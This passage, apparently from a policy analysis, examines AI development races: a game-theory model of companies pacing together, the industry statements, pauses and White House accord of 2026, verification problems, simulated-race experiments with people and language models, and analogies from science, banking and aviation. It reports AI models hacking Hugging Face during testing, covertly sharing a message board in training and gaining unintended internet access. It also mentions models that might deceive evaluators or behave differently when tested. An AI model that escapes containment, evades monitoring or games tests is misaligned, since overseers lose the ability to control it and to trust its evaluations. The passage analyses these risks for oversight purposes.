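The lead would have to be large, last until the critical moment, and not provoke an attack. These conditions would be hard to meet with open-weight models only months behind the best American ones. A government would also have to use the lead to work on safety instead of getting further ahead. In October, Rendall and colleagues judged that the Trump administration had shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would have the right goals. The White House accord of September suggests at least some concern about safety.

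The strongest part of the case for racing is probably the fear of permanent dictatorship, and the danger of racing doesn't remove that fear. How much weight it deserves depends on how likely a dictatorship is to build a superintelligence if democracies hold back.

### Do China and the United States want the same thing?

American officials have said openly that they want to win the AI race. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet the government has repeatedly relaxed its limits on selling advanced chips to China, and has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips there under certain conditions. It would be unlikely to do this if reaching superintelligence first were its top priority.

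China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, but it could pursue that goal through factory robots, medical software and cheap models without trying to build superintelligence, a system that outperforms humans at nearly everything. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh attributes the narrative of such a race almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. In October 2025, however, NBC News reported that superintelligence was becoming a subject of discussion in China.

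Public statements are weak evidence about a secret programme, and a government that is behind has good reason to play down its ambitions. China's companies are competing with American ones, and their work could give the state a head start if it decided to race. On the available evidence, both governments are competing for economic and military advantage from AI, but only the American side has openly described the goal as winning a race to AGI.

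This difference matters for the choice between racing and restraint. In the earlier example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the American decision depended on how likely China was to build a superintelligence otherwise. It should also depend on how an American project would change that likelihood. If China has not yet decided to race, a project meant to protect the United States from a Chinese superintelligence could persuade China to build one.

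## When rivals can slow down together

If an American project can push China into a race, restraint by one competitor might also encourage restraint by another. A model can capture this only if the competitors react to each other's choices. Fudenberg and Koh built such a model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which appeared twelve days after the head of Anthropic called for slower AI development in September 2026. They ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

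### Two companies and a safe level

Each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is its total progress so far. Safety research raises the safe level of capability at a steady rate $g$, which is slower than full speed. A disaster becomes possible only when the more capable company exceeds this safe level, and it would permanently end both companies' profits.

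A company with capability $A$ and a rival with capability $B$ earns profits at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A - \beta B}.$$

Each firm's own progress raises its profits at rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate $\beta$. Since $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Suppose the two companies are tied and exactly at the safe level. If both race, their profits grow at rate $\alpha - \beta$ until a disaster strikes. If both pace, meaning that they advance at speed $g$ along the safe level, their profits grow only at rate $g(\alpha - \beta)$, but they face no risk of disaster. Pacing together therefore costs each company $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ in profit growth.

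A company loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. If the rival races regardless, the company loses $(1-g)\alpha$ in growth and gets nothing back, because the rival's progress hurts it as much as before.

Fudenberg and Koh compare these two costs with the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the real hazard, which may increase as a race goes on.

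| Effective hazard | Stable outcomes | What the companies want |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Racing only | Both prefer racing together to pacing together |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | Both prefer pacing together, but neither wants to pace alone |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Pacing only | The leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does |

When plans depend only on the current capabilities and the safe level, the stable outcomes are Nash equilibria from every position. The low range is a deadlock and the middle range is a stag hunt. There is no prisoner's dilemma, because a company can't take advantage of a rival's caution for long if the rival sees it speed up and responds immediately.

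### A leader deciding whether to slow down

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, $\alpha$ is 2, $\beta$ is 1 and $g$ is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The effective hazard is 0.9, which puts the companies in the middle range. The leader is at the safe level and its rival is slightly behind. The table gives the leader's payoff relative to its initial rate of profit. The first figure follows from the same formulas as the other two.

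| Leader's plan | Rival's plan | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pace throughout | Catch up, then pace | 0.3699 |
| Race throughout | Race throughout | 0.3448 |
| Pace until the rival catches up, then race | Race throughout | 0.3396 |

A leader that slows down alone gets a short safe period but loses its lead, and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced. If its rival then slows down too, the leader ends up 7% better off. A leader that could return to racing would therefore try slowing down if it saw more than about a 17% chance that its rival would follow. This threshold is much lower than the two-thirds needed in the earlier stag hunt, because a leader that can see its rival's progress soon finds out if it has guessed wrong.

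In this equilibrium the leader has to give up its lead. The rival keeps going at full speed until it catches up, and both go slowly only after that.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. With a constant hazard of 0.45, the companies would then switch from racing to pacing, since pacing would slow a company by only a fifth. But research that only made it less dangerous to exceed the safe level would lower the hazard and make racing more attractive. This difference may matter when governments decide which safety research to fund.

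Stronger rivalry can also help companies slow down together. If $\beta$ were 1.8 instead of 1, the lower cutoff would be 0.1, because companies that mostly take profits from each other gain little when they all race.

### How much danger it takes

Suppose full-speed progress raises a company's own profits at a rate of 40% a year, while a rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 20%. Suppose also that safety research supports half of full speed, companies discount future profits at 30% a year, and the hazard is constant above the safe level. The cutoffs are then hazards of 10% and 20% a year.

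If the hazard were 5% a year, the companies would race and would not want to stop, even though the chance of a disaster within ten years would be about 39%. They accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the public's losses.

Companies can also wait too long to slow down. At a hazard of 15%, both would prefer pacing if they started at the safe level. If they were already above it, they would have to pause while safety research caught up, earning no extra profits and still facing the hazard. With these figures they would accept a pause of about a year, but if safety research needed longer, they would keep racing indefinitely.

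Threats do not widen the range much. Each company could threaten to race forever if the other stopped pacing, but Fudenberg and Koh find that, when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this sustains permanent pacing only where both companies already prefer pacing together to racing together. They also show that companies that take turns developing risky systems can sometimes earn more than they would by pacing, so an arrangement that suits both companies may still be dangerous.

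### Hidden models

Companies use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which rivals can't see the progress. A company can race in secret during that lag. By the time its rival reacts, the company has a lead the rival can't close, because both are now going at full speed.

Using the same annual figures, the next table shows how long the lag can be before pacing breaks down.

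| Hazard a year | Longest lag at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| 10% | No lag at all |
| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
| 15% | About 3 years |
| 20% or more | Any lag |

Secrecy matters most when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. With a longer lag, the companies are back in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would prefer that they both pace, but each would gain by secretly racing.

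This part of the model assumes a hidden system is harmless until the company deploys it. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* recounts a counterexample from the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. If internal systems are dangerous too, a company that races in secret faces the danger sooner, which makes secret racing less tempting. But its rivals then face a danger they don't know about.

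### Two companies and a known risk

The model has only two companies, so the leader needs just one rival to follow its example. The real race has several companies in at least two countries. If one of them kept going past the safe level, the others would lose the safety they slowed down to gain.

The companies in the model also agree on the safe level and how dangerous it is to exceed it. Suppose instead that one company puts the hazard at 5% a year and the other at 15%, with the cutoffs at 10% and 20%. The less worried company races whatever the other does. The more worried one then races too, because 15% is below the 20% at which slowing down alone becomes worthwhile. The least worried company can therefore lead the others to race.

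In the model, safety research also advances at a fixed rate, however fast the companies go. In practice, companies do much of this research themselves, so they could raise the rate by spending more on it or lower it by moving staff to the next product. If they slowed down without doing either, they would only postpone the danger.

### From the July statement to the September essay

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. It describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

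The list of signatories grew from 1,171 to 1,386 and includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. In game theory, common knowledge is something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. Such knowledge can move companies in a stag hunt towards restraint. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, added in a later version of the statement that pacing "works only if it is done internationally".

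Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* reports that on 18 August OpenAI began a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. The company did not wait for its rivals to do the same.

Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* that Amodei thought in January that slowing AI down was essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. By 12 September he had changed his mind. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he did so because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

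Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

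*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how rival CEOs endorsed the essay the same day. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at lunchtime, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

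In the model, a company that comes to believe the hazard is higher may go from preferring to race to being willing to slow down with others. This might explain why they spoke up then. Statements are easy to make and would change nothing in a deadlock, but they can help in a stag hunt.

Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, uses the term prisoner's dilemma in the Council's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. But he describes companies that are unwilling to slow down without some assurance that their rivals won't take advantage. If that assurance would be enough, the companies are in a stag hunt. Martin also sees strong pressure from the stock market, since AI shares fell after the September statements and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public.

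### Washington and Beijing

Governments were slower to respond. Parekh (2026) summed up the first weekend in *'All Together Now' in AI*, writing that Washington and Beijing "pass". Berkowitz found no similar change in attitude in China.

Amodei acknowledged that this limits what American companies can do, because Chinese projects will overtake them if they slow down by more than their lead. He later put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If it is nine months and American companies halve their speed while Chinese ones continue at full speed, the Chinese companies will catch up after 18 months. American AI will then be nine months behind where it would otherwise have been. The possible delay is shorter if American methods leak. Even a delay as long as the full lead falls short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, except perhaps at the top of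 his range.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks even a year or two would be far too little. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project believe that making the risk very small would take many years and probably require a deal with China. They want American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that they are serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail. This amounts to a unilateral slowdown by the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model, except that the leader is a whole country. It is more likely to work if China is watching American progress and would rather not race.

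The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it wouldn't give either side a way to check how fast the other is developing AI.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the six companies signed the White House accord of 29 September. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company is to hire an independent auditor to check its safety controls and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would watch over it. The text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

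Nvidia also signed, although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had opposed a slowdown earlier in the month, according to Parekh. Gan noted that the accord leaves companies free to go as fast as they like, so signing it did not contradict Huang's position. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

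Trump also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Mutual policing would be closer to what the model requires, but an auditor who reports to a company's own board does not tell its rivals anything. The accord could make pacing easier only if the other signatories received some of the auditors' findings and those findings covered how capable each company's unreleased models were.

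OpenAI had paused again when its president signed. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September after a research model gained limited internet access, and it resumed on 1 October, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Both of its pauses were short. They show that a company will sometimes stop without an agreement, as it would in the model's high-hazard range. But stopping for eleven days to repair a containment failure is a much smaller sacrifice than advancing at half speed for years, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether OpenAI would pace alone.

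### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Amodei still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

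Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's post, the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Both can be right, because six weeks may be a large part of one company's lead and still hardly affect when the whole field reaches a dangerous level. The delay covers only one company's main training run, while its smaller experiments and its rivals' work continue. Anthropic therefore delays that run by two to three weeks for each day that dangerous capabilities are postponed.

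The speed limit Amodei wants would legally require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait in the meantime. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Each delay is longer than the wait itself, presumably because the wait recurs with each new model. The delays are still fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

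The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the offer close to worthless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85. If the danger is a cliff at an unknown distance, driving slightly slower only delays the fall. The comparison is less apt if the extra time lets the driver find out where the edge is, as Amodei hopes safety research will.

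The delay matters more as a signal to rivals than for the time it adds. Anthropic gives something up by delaying, so the delay is better evidence of its intentions than an essay. Still, Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Perhaps investors thought the delay too small to matter. The signal will have worked as in the model only if other companies slow down too, and a few days later it was too early to tell whether they would.

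### Does a slowdown protect the leaders?

Some critics think the companies are mainly protecting themselves. In September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, their statements would be "just another bid for regulatory capture". Fudenberg and Koh cite similar warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz that government intervention could protect established companies and their profits. Berkowitz also reports the argument, popular in Silicon Valley, that slowing down lets less scrupulous adversaries catch up.

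The worry is reasonable. Audits and evaluators cost roughly as much for a small developer as for a large one, so they take up a larger share of the small developer's budget. A limit on progress could also keep newcomers from overtaking the companies that are ahead when it begins. An agreement between rivals to develop products more slowly also looks like a cartel, which is one reason Amodei says that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

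However, Sacks's test would not separate sincere companies from insincere ones. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that truly wants everyone to slow down still loses by slowing down alone. Refusing to go first is therefore compatible with both good and bad faith, so critics have no reason to take the companies at their word.

The profits in the model partly counter the charge. As long as no disaster happens, companies that pace together earn less at every later date than companies that race. They gain only because they are more likely to survive. The leader also loses its lead, because its rival catches up before both slow down.

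But the model leaves out the cost of development. Real companies spend enormous sums on training, and an agreement to slow down would let them save some of that money while still selling their existing AI systems. The model also leaves out customers, who would wait longer for better products, and newcomers, who might have offered cheaper ones. A slowdown could make AI safer while making its leading developers richer.

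Much of this would depend on how the rule is designed. A limit that applied only at the frontier would let smaller developers catch up, as the follower does in the model, while a limit on each company's growth from its current position would preserve today's ranking. Regulators could also prevent the companies that gain from the limit from setting it, and make it expire unless evidence of danger still justified it.

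### What verification would have to show

A company deciding whether to keep pacing needs to know how capable its rivals' best internal models are, not just the ones they sell, and to find out soon enough to respond. If the longest tolerable lag were six months, as in the example with an 11% hazard, an annual audit would be too slow.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, such as the research group METR, could shorten the lag. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would check that a company follows its own safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei says Anthropic has since begun working with them. To reassure rivals, the evaluators would have to be free to tell someone outside the company when it speeds up, though they need not reveal how it did so. It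 could be enough to report that the company's best internal model was within an agreed limit, as long as rivals trusted the evaluators and the company could not dismiss them for reporting bad news.

Companies would also have to show that they had declared every model. Tests of the declared models prove little if a company is training another one elsewhere. Large training runs need a great deal of computing power, so inspectors could compare a company's chips and electricity use with the work it reports. This check would be less useful against a project that improved existing models with little extra computing power.

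A waiting period is harder to check than a training delay. For a training delay, an evaluator would check whether a large training run had happened. Anthropic's 14-day promise covers only research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models, so an evaluator would need records of what staff and AI agents used the new model for, and would have to decide whether each project counted as capability research. Making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, could plausibly count as safety or capability research.

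Companies' own records may be incomplete. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's models shared what was in effect a message board for months during training, and that the company discovered this only after the Hugging Face hack. An outside evaluator who relied on OpenAI's monitoring would presumably have missed it too.

The safe level would be the hardest thing to verify. Inspectors could confirm that two companies were going at half speed, but not that half speed was slow enough. Evaluators can test whether a model deceives its developers or escapes from a test environment, and failing the test would show that the model was above the safe level. Passing would be weaker evidence, since the model might behave differently outside the test.

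The problem is harder still between the United States and China. The July statement says that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier. Neither government is likely to let a rival's evaluators work inside its leading companies. Inspectors might begin with what is easiest to see from outside, such as large data centres and chip shipments. Monitoring these could reveal a major training run, but it would not show how well either country's researchers were using the computing power they already had.

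## Evidence from experiments and from other fields

Models of races assume that competitors respond to incentives in particular ways, and real people may not. Researchers cannot test this by rerunning the race to transformative AI with less competition, so they have looked for evidence in simulated races and in other fields where they can measure both competition and care.

### People in a simulated race

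For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, released in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe move advanced a player 1 step. An unsafe move advanced them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The leader at the end won a prize worth £2, and tied players split it.

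The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner half of whose moves were unsafe faced a 30% chance. The loser faced no risk. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

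Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported none of them. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups played unsafely 56% of the time. They also expected people's taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members played unsafe more often, 64% of the time. Lower risk may not fully explain this, because about 69% of that group were South African, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two. The difference in unsafe play was not statistically significant in an analysis that accounted for nationality and for the link between paired players.

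The scoring may help to explain why the risk level mattered so little. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe ties and earns 59 units, including half of the 100-unit prize. A single unsafe move wins the whole prize and carries only a 6.7% risk of a setback if the maximum risk is 60%, or 10% if it is 90%. The player can then expect to earn about 103 or 99 units, respectively, so the first unsafe move is well worth the risk in both groups. But most people played unsafe far more than once, so this can't be the full explanation.

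### Copying a rival and falling behind

When the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that people responded to their rivals. When two players were level and one had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised that player's odds of playing unsafe next by about 80%, enough to turn a 50% chance into 65%. In the analysis they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds rose by only about a third. If rivals' moves had no effect, a result that strong would still occur about 6% of the time.

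The finding in the paper's title is less consistent. The next table, calculated from the fullest version of the analysis, shows how the odds of an unsafe move change when a player is one step further ahead.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe move |
|---|---|
| Both played safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both played unsafe | +23% |

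Players who had fallen behind were more likely than leaders to play unsafe, but mainly after both players had been careful. After an unsafe move, leaders were, if anything, more likely to play unsafe again. This could be because unsafe moves put people in the lead, so the leaders included many who would have played unsafe in any position.

The rules also encourage a player who is behind to take risks, because those risks carry no penalty if the player loses anyway, as in *Racing to the precipice*.

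The experiment's most important limit is that it did not vary competition. Everyone had a rival and played for the same prize, so the results show how people behave within a race but not whether racing makes them less careful. Testing that would require a comparison group that developed the technology alone or competed for a smaller prize. A setback also wiped out only the player's own earnings. People might have been more careful if it had also wiped out those of their rival or a bystander.

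### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game in August 2026 and compared seven of them with the human players over the first five rounds. The humans played unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

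The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The table gives the share of unsafe moves for five of them, for people (leaving out the first round), and for an evolutionary model like Han's earlier ones, in which successful strategies spread.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model's prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
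| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Neither people nor these five models showed the sudden switch to safety that the evolutionary model predicts. Claude Opus 5 came much closer, playing unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but it played differently. The rival's last move was the best predictor of a person's next move but hardly helped to predict GPT-5.4-nano's. People also varied more among themselves than most of the models did. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns of play, which covered 87% of all the players' games. Human players appeared in every pattern, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of the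 patterns.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older open-weight model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about the state of the race after a move and 17% of those about expected payoffs. More capable models would probably do better, but a model may make a plausible sequence of moves without having worked out the consequences.

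Instructions strongly affected how safely the models played. Pham and colleagues had each model act as a company and varied how much its imaginary executive liked risk. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company let AI agents make such decisions, how cautiously it acted could therefore depend on its choice of model and the wording of the prompt.

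The project also included races between three, four and five copies of the same model, which is relevant to the theoretical claim that more competitors make a race more dangerous. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. These results don't settle whether the claim is true, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt.

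### How closely other fields resemble AI

Researchers can control the rules of a race in experimental games, but the stakes are tiny. Science, banking and aviation have real stakes, although each lacks some of the conditions that matter in AI.

| Condition | Structural biology | Banking | Airlines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large prize for coming first | Moderate | No | No | Possibly very large |
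| Shared hazard | No | Partly, since one failure can spread | Slight, since a crash can put people off flying | Yes, for the worst disasters |
| Visible quality | Yes, through standard scores | Partly | Crashes are visible, but maintenance mostly isn't | Reliability is visible, but rare dangers mostly aren't |
| Liability | Very little | Limited, because insurance covers depositors | Substantial | Limited to what a company can pay |
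| Strong safety regulator | No | Yes | Yes | Not yet |

### Rushed science in structural biology

Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins, often by crystallizing a protein and passing X-rays through the crystal. Several teams may be working on the same protein in secret, and the first to publish gets more of the credit. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied 20,434 new structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Its records show roughly how long each team took between collecting its X-ray data and submitting a result. They also include objective measures of quality, such as how detailed the data are and how well the proposed structure fits them.

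Hill and Stein measured competition in two ways, since no archive records how threatened a team felt. They estimated each protein's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite its structure, using facts known in advance, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. They also identified actual races, in which a second team had already submitted its own structure of the same protein when the first team's became public.

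Among ordinary laboratories, structures at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th (roughly 10% against 6%). Teams also finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, and their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure below about three-quarters of the others.

Important proteins might be harder to solve, but allowing for size and complexity reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded structural-genomics groups, whose mission is to map many kinds of protein and which publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% elsewhere. If difficulty explained the whole gap, quality should have fallen as steeply with rising potential in these groups as in others. It fell less steeply, which leaves a gap of about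 0.4 standard deviations that competition could explain.

The direct comparison is less convincing. Teams in an actual race finished about five months sooner than others, but the quality of their work was almost identical. Hill and Stein attribute this to noise, because a recorded race is a poor measure of how much competition a team expected. They find large effects on both speed and quality when they instead compare human proteins, which attract more races, with those of other species. But this kind of noise should shrink the speed and quality estimates by a similar factor, and the direct estimates are 12 times smaller than the human protein ones for speed and almost 400 times smaller for quality. Perhaps better laboratories end up in more races, which would hide some of the harm, or perhaps human proteins are harder to solve well for reasons unrelated to competition.

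A survey experiment by Hill and Stein gives cleaner evidence that competition changes behaviour, because it assigned competition at random. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Some read that a rival was probably doing the same work, and others that nobody was. Those with a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months instead of 17, but planned only 3.4% fewer quality checks overall. The reduction was between 5% and 10% for repeating key experiments and running extra ones. Scientists in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers. The project was imaginary, and fewer than one in ten of the people contacted completed the survey. The results still suggest that people facing a rival save time mostly in ways other than skipping checks, perhaps by working longer hours or dropping other projects.

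The prize for winning these races is modest. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention. Competition can evidently make people hurry even when the winner doesn't take everything and experts can check the quality afterwards.

Other scientists later recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. Hill and Stein estimate that this work has cost a total of $1.5–8.8 billion since 1971. AI companies can likewise fix many faults after release, but they cannot undo a disaster.

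### Banks with less to lose

Economists disagree about whether competition increases risk in banking. Keeley (1990) argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* that it does, to explain why American banks ran into serious trouble in the 1980s after decades of relative calm. A bank with few competitors has a valuable licence because it can expect good profits for years, which it would lose if it failed.

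Suppose a risky loan has a 90% chance of earning a bank an extra profit of 10 and a 10% chance of ruining it. The expected gain is 9. If the bank's future profits are worth 150, the expected loss is 15, so it refuses the loan. If competition cuts those future profits to 50, the expected loss falls to 5 and the loan becomes attractive. Depositors have little reason to object, because the government insures their money. Keeley tested this idea on 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986, using data described in an earlier version of the study, *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking* (1988). Keeley concluded that competition had reduced the value of bank licences, and that banks had responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital to absorb losses.

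Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, called the evidence "mixed" and described an opposing mechanism, in which less competition makes banks riskier. Banks with little competition can charge more for loans. Borrowers who owe more interest have reason to choose riskier projects, since a safe one may not earn enough to repay the debt. More of them then default.

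Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2006) point out in *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* that most studies measured either risk or competition well, but not both. They found no evidence that competition reduced stability. Critics of AI races often have the same problem, because they can count competitors more easily than they can measure the danger.

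Keeley's mechanism could apply to AI companies with thin profits and little cash. But a company that expects an enormous prize has a lot to lose, which could make it more careful as well as more hurried. Boyd and de Nicoló's mechanism has no obvious counterpart in AI because it depends on what borrowers do when interest rates rise.

More careful behaviour can also fail to produce safer outcomes. In the model from *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, competition can make banks choose safer loans because they are closer to failure. These banks still fail more often because lower profit margins leave them less protection when loans go bad. Similarly, an AI company might take more precautions as competition grew and still become more dangerous, for example if it had less time to respond when a precaution failed.

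### Airlines after 1978

Until 1978, the American government controlled airline fares and routes. It then let airlines compete on both but kept its safety rules. By 1987, according to Moses and Savage, many people believed that competition was pushing airlines to spend less on safety and letting inexperienced companies into the market. Magazines ran cover stories about crashes and near misses, and regulators had recently imposed record fines on well-known airlines.

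The death rate on scheduled domestic flights had been falling for years, and the record up to 1986 shows no sign that deregulation interrupted the decline, as critics had feared it would. This doesn't prove that competition was harmless, because aircraft and air traffic control were also changing. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially the small and medium-sized ones. Competition may therefore have made the least profitable airlines less safe while flying as a whole became safer.

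Passengers can't easily tell how well an airline maintains its aircraft. An airline that spends more than its rivals on maintenance may therefore be unable to charge more for it, and one that spends less may not lose customers until something goes wrong. AI companies face a similar problem with tests for rare dangers. The main difference is that when competition between airlines increased, they already had a regulator with detailed rules, inspectors and long experience of accidents. The evidence from aviation is therefore encouraging about regulated competition, but it is much less informative about competition between AI companies today.

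Regulators do not always prevent mistakes either. Boeing developed the 737 MAX while competing with a new Airbus model, and American regulators approved the plane. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the rest within days of the second crash, and Boeing had to correct the flight-control system before the planes could return to service. The aviation industry can learn from accidents this way because the rest of the industry and its regulators can still act after even a terrible crash.

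## How AI companies have treated safety under competition

Nobody keeps a record of AI companies' safety comparable to the one aviation regulators build by inspecting airlines and investigating crashes. Outsiders rely mostly on the companies' own policies, a few press reports based on unnamed sources, and accounts from people who have quit. These sources show fairly clearly that companies consider their rivals when deciding how careful to be. They provide much weaker evidence on whether competition has made any released model more dangerous.

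Good evidence that racing erodes safety would show that safety work got worse, that rivals were the reason, and that the decline would not have happened anyway. Most known cases meet only one or two of these conditions.

### Permission to match a careless rival

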